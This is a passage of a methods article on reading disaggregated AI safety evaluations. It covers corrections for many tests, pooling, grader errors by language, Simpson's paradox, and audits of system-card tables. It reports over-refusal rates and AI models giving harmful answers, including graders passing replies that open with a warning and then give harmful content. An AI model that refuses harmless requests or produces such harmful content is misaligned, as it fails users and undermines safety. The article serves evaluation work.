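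Comparing p-values between groups is a common mistake. The same textbook chapter describes a trial of vitamin D for pregnant women that found a significant rise in calcium levels in bottle-fed babies (p = 0.0002) but not in breast-fed ones (p = 0.44). The difference between the two effects could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22). Similarly, a significant drop in Hindi and a non-significant one in Arabic may only mean that the Hindi test had more prompts.

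### False alarms in 112 tests

If a developer tests 112 cells at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect 5.6 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 99.7% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value below 0.00045. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but detecting Arabic's 3-point drop in a single cell would then take about 1,470 paired prompts instead of 610. Testing all 112 cells at that size would take about 165,000 prompts.

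False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their average share of the flagged cells to 5%. Xu and Wu used the most common version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, for their 900 test items. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/112, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The developer then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that cell and every cell before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0011, 0.0017 and 0.0040. Their limits are 0.00045, 0.00089, 0.00134, 0.00179 and 0.00223. If no later p-value is below its limit, the developer flags four cells, whereas Bonferroni would flag one.

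This is a reasonable way to decide which cells to investigate, since a false alarm wastes only some staff time. A developer can also test the seven languages first, which needs a much milder correction, then search the 112 cells for possible changes and check those on new prompts.

Comparing more than two models requires more tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) ran six models on 1,497 shared questions, which makes 15 pairwise comparisons. He argues that claims about which model is better need pairing of results by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

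### Borrowing strength for small groups

The cells with the most extreme results are often just the ones with the fewest prompts. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each group's estimate towards what the other groups suggest. Kawano and colleagues use a model from survey statistics in which the pooled estimate is

g × (the group's own change) + (1 − g) × (the change expected from the other groups)

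with g = σ²/(σ² + s²). Here σ is how much the true changes vary between groups, and s is the standard error of this group's estimate. Suppose the average change is zero and σ is 1 point. A cell that fell 3 points with a standard error of 2 has a g of 0.2, so its pooled estimate is −0.6. A cell with the same drop and a standard error of 0.5 has a g of 0.8 and a pooled estimate of −2.4.

Kawano and colleagues tested this on a benchmark and on human-graded traffic from a deployed system. They knew every outcome in both, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. The pooled estimates were more accurate than separate ones, and the 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. One version uses nested categories, so that the estimate for an Arabic cell can move towards those for other Arabic cells instead of towards the overall average.

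The same formula would shrink a real, severe loss in a small, unusual group, because with few prompts such a loss looks like noise. Kawano and colleagues note that the model's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. Developers should therefore publish the unpooled change and the number of prompts next to the pooled estimate. For groups with very few items, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a pooling model that works with counts of right and wrong answers. This model can estimate a failure rate above zero for a group with no failures in 20 prompts.

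### Gross change when nothing has changed

Random error raises gross change by an amount that can be estimated from the standard errors. If nothing had really changed, a group whose change has a standard error of s would still show an average absolute change of about 0.8s. In the test of 10,000 prompts, random error alone would produce a gross change of about 0.26 points. Over 112 cells, with the ±2.4 points worked out above, it would produce about 1 point, nearly as much as the real gross change of 1.12 in case A.

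Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that noise inflates several common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, especially when the groups are small. The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate intervals by resampling the existing data, adds more noise, so its intervals can miss the true value. They derived a corrected estimate of the variance between groups and applied it to a real data set, where differences that had looked significant no longer did.

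For gross change, a developer can find out how much noise to expect by shuffling the models' labels:

1. For each prompt, toss a coin, and on heads swap the old and new models' results.
2. Recalculate the change in every group and the gross change, with the same groups and weights.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose gross change is at least as large as the real one. Add one to this count and one to the number of shuffles, then divide the first by the second to get the p-value.

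If the developer has several answers per prompt, it pools both models' answers to each prompt and randomly assigns half to each model. Xu and Wu shuffled their answers this way and reran their whole classification after each shuffle. If the prompts are translations, the developer should swap all versions of a prompt together.

In the invented test, the shuffled gross changes would average about 0.26 points, and practically none would reach the observed 1.12. It is better to publish both numbers than to subtract 0.26 from 1.12, which would overcorrect because noise adds little to a change that is already several times its standard error. The shuffles can also give a threshold for the worst cell. If the developer records the largest drop in any cell in each shuffle, an observed drop bigger than 95% of these is unlikely to be a false alarm, however many cells there are.

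### Graders that make more mistakes in one language

All these methods take the safe and unsafe labels as correct. In most safety tests an AI grader assigns them, and more prompts don't reduce its systematic errors. Let θ be the true share of safe answers, a the share of safe answers that the grader marks safe, and b the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the measured rate is then

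θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b)

If the grader is equally accurate for both models, the measured change is the true change multiplied by a + b − 1. The table shows how this can affect the Arabic results if the grader recognizes 95% of safe answers.

| Invented Arabic data | True rate | Unsafe answers caught | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86% | 70% | 85.9% |
| New model, same grader accuracy | 83% | 70% | 84.0% |
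| New model, grader misses more | 83% | 50% | 87.4% |
| No real change, grader misses more | 86% | 50% | 88.7% |

The old model's measured rate is almost exactly right because the two kinds of error cancel, but the 3-point drop appears as a drop of about 2 points. If the new model's unsafe answers are harder to recognize, the drop appears as a gain of 1.5 points. The last row shows an apparent gain of 2.8 points even though nothing changed.

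A model that adds more warnings could appear safer to an automated grader without being safer. Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages and had people check the grader's labels (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The most common reason for disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted. People and the grader disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds on a second look, so not every disagreement is the grader's mistake.

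Other evidence is mixed. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found similar agreement between people and a grader in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of only about 0.64 across South Asian languages, though its grader chose among four labels instead of two. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) checked 600 answers in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The grader was wrong on 45 of them, and in 32 of those cases it mistook an answer for a refusal. On harmful requests, such errors make a model look safer than it is.

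Averages can hide these differences too. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had two graders label about 3,150 answers and calls their differences minor, with a 1.68% gap in the number they marked safe. They marked 305 and 307 answers safe in English, but 88 and 111 in Swahili, a gap of about 7 percentage points. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) supports its graders by citing average agreement of about 94% across languages, which doesn't show how well they did in the weakest one.

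The wording of the grader's instructions can also change scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use them to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Across the 12 versions, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied by 24.2 points, from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. By type of request, the rate varied most for copyright, by 39.6 points, and didn't change for harassment. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

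A developer that rewords its grader's instructions between releases therefore has to regrade the old model's answers with the new wording. This removes one source of error, but the choice of wording still affects the comparison. In Zhang's results, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10 points under one wording and 32 under another.

With human labels for a sample of answers, a developer can estimate a and b and correct the measured rate:

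θ = (measured rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the second row of the table, this turns 84.0% back into 83%. The correction also increases the standard error, by about half when a + b − 1 is 0.65, not counting the uncertainty in a and b.

The grader's error rates have to be estimated in the right language and for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with a grader whose a + b − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying one model's error rates to both can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases the corrected result favored the worse model with high confidence. Labelling a random sample of 100 Arabic answers from the old model wouldn't be enough to check for this, because only about 14 would be unsafe, too few to tell whether the grader catches 70% of unsafe answers or 50%. Lee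 and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many safe and unsafe answers to add based on which kind the grader gets wrong more often.

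## Deciding whether the groups or the total should guide action

Even when every group change is real, the groups and the total can support opposite decisions. In case B, the new model is worse in every language, but its headline score hasn't changed. Always relying on the groups fails when the model itself changes which group a request falls into, or when the developer redraws the groups.

### One table, two right answers

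Simpson noticed that the same numbers can justify acting on the group results in one situation and on the total in another. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why with an invented drug study.

| Patients who recovered | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| **All** | **20 of 40 (50%)** | **16 of 40 (40%)** |

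The drug seems to help patients overall but to harm both men and women. Men recover more often with or without it, and they make up three quarters of the patients who took it. Since a drug can't change a patient's sex, the right comparison is between patients of the same sex, which shows that the drug is harmful. If the treated and untreated groups each had equal numbers of men and women, 40% would recover with the drug and 50% without it.

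Now suppose the rows show blood pressure after treatment, with "low" in place of "men" and "high" in place of "women". The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so 30 of the 40 treated patients end up in the low group, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated ones. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out this benefit. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the total is the right guide, and the drug raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

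Pearl's test for telling such cases apart, the back-door criterion, starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. To measure the effect of X on Y, an analyst should split the data by Z if two conditions hold:

1. Z is not an effect of X, even indirectly.
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

In the first version of the study, sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. This creates a path from the drug back to sex and on to recovery, and splitting by sex blocks it. Blood pressure fails the first condition. When Z passes both, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the effect as

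P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

where do(X) means that somebody sets X instead of just observing it. If X is the model, Y a safe answer and Z the language, this is the fixed-weight score.

Pearl also proves a "sure-thing" theorem, which says that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' shares. This is the rule that fixed shares prevent a reversal, applied to the effects of actions. He thinks Simpson's paradox surprises people because they read the percentages as effects, for which a reversal would be impossible if the shares stayed fixed. Some philosophers disagree because reversals also surprise people in examples with bags of coloured marbles, which involve no cause and effect. This dispute is about psychology and doesn't affect the use of the criterion.

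Splitting the data into more groups doesn't always bring an analyst closer to the truth. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age whose parents have the same income.

### What moved the mix

Suppose the developer in case B launched its product in American schools in the same week that it released the new model, and the launch brought in the extra English requests. The mix is then like sex in the drug study, because it differs between the two models for a reason unrelated to either. The developer should hold the mix fixed when comparing the models, which gives a loss of 0.74 points on today's traffic or 0.93 on the old traffic.

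The answer changes if the model itself caused the change in the mix of users. In another invented case, 2,000 of every 100,000 conversations include a request for help with fraud, half from casual users and half from persistent users. The old model helps the casual users 8% of the time and the persistent users 12% of the time, so it gives 200 harmful answers, or 10% of the fraud requests. The new model refuses so clearly that the casual users stop asking. It still helps the persistent users 12% of the time, so it gives 120 harmful answers.

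A developer that applied the new 12% rate to the old total of 2,000 fraud requests would expect 240 harmful answers, 40 more than before, but the actual number fell by 80. The total is the right guide here because the model caused the drop in requests. The rate rose only because the remaining users were harder to refuse, and the model didn't get worse with either kind of user. If the casual users took their requests to another chatbot, though, the public benefit is smaller than the drop of 80 suggests.

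A real effect on the total isn't always a good one. If Arabic speakers in case B left because the new model served them badly, the shift towards English is also an effect of the model, and the model's total effect on the headline score is zero. But driving away Arabic speakers isn't a safety improvement. The back-door criterion can identify the size of an effect, but whether the effect is good has to be judged separately.

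Sometimes both the total and the group figures are useful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Someone estimating the pill's overall effect on clots needs to count both effects. A chemist trying to make a safer pill needs the effect of the chemical alone, which means holding pregnancy fixed. Similarly, a team that wants to fix a model's replies needs to compare replies to similar requests, even if the model also changed what people ask.

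Developers often won't know why the mix of groups changed. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) agrees that the total should guide a decision when the action influences the grouping variable. Otherwise, it uses a third factor that explains why the two are correlated. But it notes that people usually can't observe this factor directly, and that different candidates for it can lead to different answers.

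A developer can avoid much of this guesswork with an experiment that randomly gives some users the old model and others the new one during the same weeks. A school launch then affects both sets of users equally. If the launch caused the shift in case B, both sets will send 80% of their harmful requests in English, and the old model will score 95.64% and the new model 94.90%. If the new model caused the shift, only its users will send 80% in English, and both models will score 94.90%. The experiment can still miss effects that spread between users, such as news that the new model is easy to trick.

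### When a classifier redraws the groups

Some developers use a classifier to label each conversation as low or high risk. In this invented example, a developer makes the classifier stricter, so 100 borderline conversations move from low to high risk. The model had answered 90 of them safely.

| Invented data | Before: safe / total | Before: rate | After: safe / total | After: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
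| Low risk | 874 / 900 | 97.1% | 784 / 800 | 98.0% |
| High risk | 70 / 100 | 70.0% | 160 / 200 | 80.0% |
| **All** | **944 / 1,000** | **94.4%** | **944 / 1,000** | **94.4%** |

Both groups' safety rates rose, although no reply changed. The borderline conversations had a safety rate of 90%, below the low-risk average and above the high-risk one, so moving them from the low-risk group to the high-risk group raised both averages. These gains are misleading, so the total is the right guide here.

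Holding the shares fixed doesn't help. At the old shares of 90% and 10%, the new rates give a score of 96.2%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points. Fixed weights work only if "high risk" means the same thing before and after. The developer can ensure that by running the same version of the classifier on both sets of conversations, which would show no change in either group.

Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to. Alvan Feinstein and colleagues named it in *The Will Rogers phenomenon* (1985), which compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the later patients in all three main stages of the disease. But new scans had found small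 spreads of cancer that doctors would once have missed, so some patients were put in a worse stage than they would have been before. These patients did worse than the others in their old stage but better than those already in the new one, which raised survival in both stages. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which new scans couldn't change, survival was similar in both periods.

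Survival also rose for the patients as a whole, which the researchers link to a change in when they started counting survival. So a total can also mislead if the way cases enter the data changes. A safety team would have this problem if it started sampling conversations earlier, before users had made their most difficult requests.

The same issue complicates hospital quality measures. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) reviews an American rule on how many groups of lymph nodes surgeons must check during lung cancer operations. It describes a study of 16,800 patients with no cancer found in their nodes. Survival rose with the number of nodes examined, up to about 11 to 16. The study's researchers attributed this to fewer staging errors rather than to any benefit from removing the nodes.

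A classifier can also change the replies. Suppose the high-risk label triggers stricter safeguards that make six of the ten unsafe borderline replies safe. The total rises from 94.4% to 95.0%, a real improvement. The high-risk rate rises from 70% to 83%, but 10 of those 13 points come from relabelling.

### Why a gap between groups may not be unfair

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal performance across groups is unreliable evidence of unfairness, even when the data are plentiful and representative and the model fits them well. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, studies models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease.

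They use causal graphs to describe how groups can differ. In the first two patterns below, people's characteristics influence the outcome. In the last two, the outcome influences the characteristics, as when a disease causes symptoms.

| Pattern | What differs between groups | What is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each characteristic is | The chance of the outcome, given the characteristics |
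| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome, given the characteristics | How common each characteristic is |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The characteristics of people with a given outcome |
| Presentation shift | The characteristics of people with a given outcome | How common the outcome is |

They also study combinations of these patterns, as well as data that leave some people out. None of the basic patterns or their combinations requires the best possible predictor to perform equally well in every group.

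In an invented example of covariate shift, some patients have a 10% chance of a disease and others a 50% chance, and no available information could improve on those odds. The best predictor misclassifies 10% of the first kind of patient and 50% of the second. Its error rate is 14% in a group where 90% of patients are of the first kind, and 30% in a group with equal numbers of each. The predictor treats similar patients identically, and the gap comes entirely from the mix of patients.

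To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group's score with that of the whole population, reweighted to resemble the group:

T = group's score − reweighted population's score

In the example, reweighting the whole population to resemble the second group also gives an error rate of 30%, so T is zero and the mix explains the gap. Which variable to match depends on the causal graph. Matching people's characteristics works under covariate shift. Matching the outcome works under label shift, but only if the model doesn't use group membership to make its predictions.

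The researchers tested this in seven simulated settings with 70,000 cases each, and the results generally agreed with the theory. They then used California census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Characteristics such as age, education and occupation explained much of the difference in the models' performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but generally not for insurance. Adding people's race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

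Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing these controlled comparisons alongside ordinary group results, and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose. They warn that T can be zero for a bad model. If a model judges a certain kind of patient poorly because it saw few of them in training, it will do equally badly with those patients in every group. Matching the groups then removes the gap, even though the group with more such patients still gets worse care. Both kinds of comparison are unreliable if the data leave people out in an unknown way. A safety team would have this problem if it learned of harmful answers only from user reports and Arabic speakers reported fewer of them.

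The argument applies only partly to chatbots. Arabic requests may score lower because more of them concern difficult topics, and a developer should check for that before blaming the model's Arabic. But a chatbot could in principle refuse every clearly harmful request, while a disease predictor has to make some errors because the outcome is uncertain. A safety gap in a chatbot is therefore still a fault, even if a harder mix of requests explains it. And a harder mix can't explain a decline between two models that answered the same prompts.

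### Whether one group's gain can pay for another's loss

Causal analysis can show that a new model helps English speakers and harms Arabic speakers, but it can't settle whether to release the model. The same question comes up with real training methods. Paraschou and colleagues tested training that made models less biased about gender but worse on some questions about appearance. They call for methods that address several kinds of bias together.

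The next table compares five invented options on the same 100,000 harmful requests, with the old shares of 70% English, 20% Hindi and 10% Arabic.

| Invented data | English | Hindi | Arabic | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 97.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 5,100 |
| Case A | 97.8% | 90.7% | 83.0% | 5,100 |
| Case B | 96.6% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 6,030 |
| Arabic-first model | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 7,200 |
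| New model for English, old for the rest | 97.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 4,540 |

Under the rule of **minimizing total expected harm**, a harmful answer counts the same whoever asked for it. This makes most sense when the victim is someone other than the person asking. A person who loses their savings to a scam is no better off if the scammer asked for help in English instead of Arabic. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued more generally that people with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the best average outcome.

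If all failures are equally serious, the old model and case A are equally good under the rule. The rule rejects case B, which adds 930 harmful answers on the old traffic and 740 on the new. If the model caused the shift in traffic, the two headline scores are equal, and the decision depends on the volume of requests and what happened to the people who left.

The main objection is that small gains for a majority can outweigh a large loss to a minority. If English had gained 1.0 points in case A instead of 0.8, the new model would give 140 fewer harmful answers overall, and the rule would favor it despite 560 more in Hindi and Arabic. A defender can reply that blocking the release would leave more victims in total, and that those additional victims matter too. The rule can also give more weight to an Arabic failure if it does more damage, for instance because the user has no crisis line in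 Arabic. The weakest language also affects the total because a determined attacker can translate a request into it. This last argument is weaker for self-harm, where the person asking is usually the one who gets hurt.

One rule is to protect the worst-off group, here Arabic speakers, because a further loss would fall on people who are already badly served. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose basic institutions that do the best for those at the bottom. Machine-learning researchers have a similar goal when they train models to maximize performance in the worst group. The rule rejects both case A and case B, because the lowest rate falls from 86% to 83% in one and to 82.5% in the other.

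Applied strictly, the rule would also choose the Arabic-first model, which prevents 100 harmful answers in Arabic but adds 2,200 in English and Hindi. The usual response is to give the worst-off group extra but limited weight. Any weight above 1 on Arabic failures is enough to reject case A, while choosing the Arabic-first model would take a weight above 22. Limiting the weight avoids the extreme result, but someone has to choose the weight, as under the first rule.

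The rule also depends on finding the worst-off group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this group may be defined by a combination of traits, such as age and gender. The group may also be too small to measure well. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on using AI to simulate survey respondents, warns that data from thirty people can't support a strong claim about a group in either direction.

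**Letting no group get worse** means rejecting a new model if it does worse for any group. Arabic speakers get nothing from the English gain in case A, and nobody asked them whether they would accept the trade. The developer could also keep the old model. This rule rejects case A for its losses in Hindi and Arabic, and case B for its losses in all three languages. It also rejects the Arabic-first model, so it protects majorities as well as minorities.

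But the rule blocks an upgrade if any group does worse, and few upgrades would pass that test. Xu and Wu found reliable declines on some questions in all nine of their comparisons. The rule also favors whoever the old model served best. If a new model did much better in Arabic and slightly worse in English, the rule would block it and preserve the existing gap. Defenders of the rule can limit it to groups named in advance and to losses larger than an agreed margin. They can also have it require repairing the model or changing the release, rather than keeping the old model forever.

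The last row of the table is one such change. In case A, the developer could use the new model for English and keep the old one for Hindi and Arabic. That would leave 4,540 harmful answers instead of 5,100, and no language would get worse. This option is better than either model alone under the rule of minimizing harm, and it ties with the old model under the worst-off rule. But the developer would have to maintain two models and decide which should answer messages that mix languages. Hindi and Arabic speakers would also miss any other improvements in the new model. In case B this option doesn't help, because the new model is worse in every language.

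## Checking a published safety report for hidden offsets

Someone reading a system card can't choose the groups, rerun the tests or see the traffic. But the group results have to add up to the headline score, so a reader can often work out more than the developer wrote down. Five questions are worth asking about any safety percentage:

1. What did the developer pool to get it? Besides languages and harm categories, look for products, system prompts and model settings.
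2. Did both models take the same test?
3. How much weight does each group have?
4. Which groups' results did the developer publish, and did it give numbers or only describe them?
5. What do the published numbers imply about the missing ones?

### A card with results for every language

Readers can do a fairly complete check of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic ran the new model and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the same prompts in seven languages and published the results for each language.

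| Language | Over-refusal, Opus 4.5 | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 | Change | Harmless responses, Opus 4.5 | Harmless responses, Opus 4.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22% | 0.37% | +0.15 | 99.48% | 99.11% | −0.37 |
| Arabic | 1.35% | 1.09% | −0.26 | 99.82% | 99.87% | +0.05 |
| Mandarin | 0.79% | 0.56% | −0.23 | 99.66% | 99.64% | −0.02 |
| French | 0.59% | 0.54% | −0.05 | 99.82% | 99.72% | −0.10 |
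| Korean | 0.92% | 0.82% | −0.10 | 99.64% | 99.72% | +0.08 |
| Russian | 0.46% | 0.35% | −0.11 | 99.59% | 99.61% | +0.02 |
| Hindi | 1.49% | 1.06% | −0.43 | 99.83% | 99.78% | −0.05 |
| **All** | **0.83%** | **0.68%** | **−0.15** | **99.69%** | **99.64%** | **−0.05** |

The plain average of the seven languages matches the published total in every column, for this model and the two others in the card, so each language has a seventh of the weight.

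Over-refusal fell in six languages and rose in English. The total fell because English counts for so little. If s is the share of English and the other six languages split the rest equally, the total stays level when

0.15s = 0.197(1 − s)

where 0.197 is the average drop in the other six. That gives an s of 0.57. So if more than 57% of a product's harmless but sensitive requests are in English, its users would see more unnecessary refusals from the new model, not fewer.

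English also accounts for almost all of the small drop in harmless responses. Harmful answers in English rose from 0.52% to 0.89% of harmful requests. If English had 70% of the weight, as in the invented example, the overall harmless rate would have dropped by 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.05.

The card gives margins of error only for the totals, but these can be scaled to give rough margins for a single language. Harmless responses in English changed by −0.37 ± 0.25 points, which is probably a real change, and over-refusal changed by +0.15 ± 0.17 points, which could be chance.

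The text next to such a table needs checking too. Anthropic writes that over-refusal fell slightly from Opus 4.5 but stayed above that of two smaller models, and that this trend was "consistent across all tested languages". Over-refusal was higher than in the smaller models in every language, but it didn't fall in English. Anthropic does note that English had the lowest score on harmful requests.

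Each total pools languages and also averages two settings, one in which the model answers right away and one in which it reasons at length first. Over-refusal fell from 0.93% to 0.56% with the longer reasoning and rose from 0.74% to 0.80% without it. The increase is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that over-refusal improved for people who leave the reasoning off.

The same card reports a second test, for which Anthropic generated 140,000 harder prompts, half of them harmless, and ran them only in English. On the harmless prompts, over-refusal fell from 0.83% for Opus 4.5 to 0.04% for Opus 4.6. English over-refusal therefore clearly fell on this set, though it may have risen on the first. The harder set had no questions about high-yield explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was more cautious than on others. That caution could explain any rise on the first set, but confirming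 this would require a table of results by both language and subject.

### When the test changes between cards

Anthropic had already published results by language in the Opus 4.5 card in November 2025. The over-refusal rates in that card are very different from the ones the same model got three months later.

| Over-refusal, Claude Opus 4.5 | In the Opus 4.5 card | In the Opus 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|
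| English | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| Arabic | 0.32% | 1.35% |
| Mandarin | 0.30% | 0.79% |
| French | 0.24% | 0.59% |
| Korean | 0.17% | 0.92% |
| Russian | 0.22% | 0.46% |
| Hindi | not tested | 1.49% |
| **All** | **0.23%** | **0.83%** |

Between the two cards, Anthropic added Hindi and a category of prompts about high-yield explosives, and it attributes the differences to the new prompts and languages. Without Hindi, the average in the newer card would be 0.72%, so adding Hindi accounts for only about 0.1 points of the 0.6-point rise. The rest comes from changes within the six languages that were there before.

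Over-refusal fell from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 when both models were run on the same test, but a reader who took each model's score from its own card would conclude that it had tripled, from 0.23% to 0.68%. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to compare two models only when they appear in the same table.

That rule also works for the Opus 4.5 card. Its table shows over-refusal rising from 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5. The rate rose in all six languages, so no changes cancelled across languages, and Anthropic correctly describes the increase as consistent across them.

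Developers usually warn readers about such changes. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to "routine evaluation updates". OpenAI cites new datasets, graders and policies, as well as changes to the older models. It compares a new model with recent snapshots of earlier ones, which may not behave exactly like the versions it tested at launch.

Developers may also rename or merge categories between reports. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests because they overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. A reader who matched categories by name would think OpenAI had dropped the violence test and added one for gore. The merger matters more for finding offsets because a rise in hateful content and a fall in harassment could now cancel within a single row.

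### What one pooled percentage leaves open

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a harmless response rate of 96.34% (±0.16) without a system prompt, pooled over 16 policy areas and seven languages. The same table gives 97.46% (±0.13) for Claude Opus 4.8, and the margins of error are too small to explain the drop. But the section on harmful requests has no table by language like those in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards, though three cards are too few to establish a trend.

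A Hindi or Arabic speaker can still work out some limits. For a group with share w and a headline score of H, the lowest possible rate is

1 − (1 − H) / w

which is what the group would score if every failure fell in it. If the seven languages have equal weight, as they did for Opus 4.6, the result for Opus 5 is 74.4%. The headline score shows only that Opus 5 responds harmlessly to somewhere between 74.4% and 100% of the Hindi requests. For a single combination of policy area and language, there is no lower limit at all. One of 112 equal combinations makes up 0.9% of the test, and 3.66% of the answers were harmful, so the model could have failed every prompt in four of the combinations.

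The change in each language is just as uncertain. If the average of seven languages drops by 1.12 points, their individual changes add up to a drop of 7.84 points. Each language could have lost 1.12 points. Hindi could have lost all 7.84 while the rest stayed level, or it could have gained a point while the other six lost about 1.5 each. The small differences between languages in the Opus 4.6 card make the extreme cases unlikely, but those results are for a different model and an easier test.

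In the report's text, Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to two policy areas, illegal substances and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave more practical detail than was appropriate for reducing harm. For example, it gave users personalized numeric targets in conversations about disordered eating. If those two areas accounted for the whole drop, and each had a sixteenth of the weight, their scores would have fallen by about 9 points on average. Anthropic describes the overall rate as "slightly below" that of recent models, which is fair for the total but could badly understate the change for someone with an eating disorder.

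### Two products in two columns

The same table has a second column, for the claude.ai chat service.

| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses, Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Harmless responses, Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Over-refusal, Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Over-refusal, Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Other companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. The drop in harmless responses is more than four times as large there as on claude.ai, so a company that relied on the claude.ai column would underestimate how much its own product could change. Anthropic attributes the higher rates of harmless responses on claude.ai to the safety instructions in its system prompt. Those instructions may also lead the models to refuse harmless requests, which both do more often on claude.ai.

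The columns also differ in their reasoning settings, though. Opus 5 always reasons before it answers on claude.ai, while its API score averages results with and without reasoning. This might explain some of the 2.2-point difference between its two scores. The mix of settings can also affect comparisons between models, because Anthropic averages both settings for models that offer both and uses only the reasoning results for models that always reason.

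Reporting each product in its own column prevents a reversal. Suppose 50% of harmful requests came through claude.ai with Opus 4.8, and 85% with Opus 5. With these hypothetical shares and the real rates, the pooled score would rise from 98.13% to 98.21%, even though Opus 5 scored lower in both products.

In the child-safety results, a decline on the API exactly offsets a gain on claude.ai when the two products are weighted equally. The test uses long conversations in which a simulated user tries to lead the model towards harmful answers over several turns. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 86% of these conversations on the API, down from 89% for Opus 4.8, and in 99% on claude.ai, up from 96%. The average is 92.5% for both models. Each figure has a margin of 2 to 4 points, so the API decline could easily be chance and the claude.ai gain only just stands out. Anthropic's description of the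 two models as comparable is therefore defensible, but it wouldn't be enough for someone running an API product that minors use. Anthropic says that weaker behavior was concentrated on the API and encourages developers there to add safeguards like those on claude.ai.

Both columns also leave out the extra protections that Anthropic applies in production, such as real-time monitoring.

### Losses reported in words

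Sometimes the only sign of an offset is a sentence in the summary. In its September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic calls the model's results on the standard content tests "broadly comparable" to those of Opus 5. A few lines later, it reports that in long conversations the new model improved on biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. A phrase like "broadly comparable" is best read as a claim about an average, so the results for each group still need checking.

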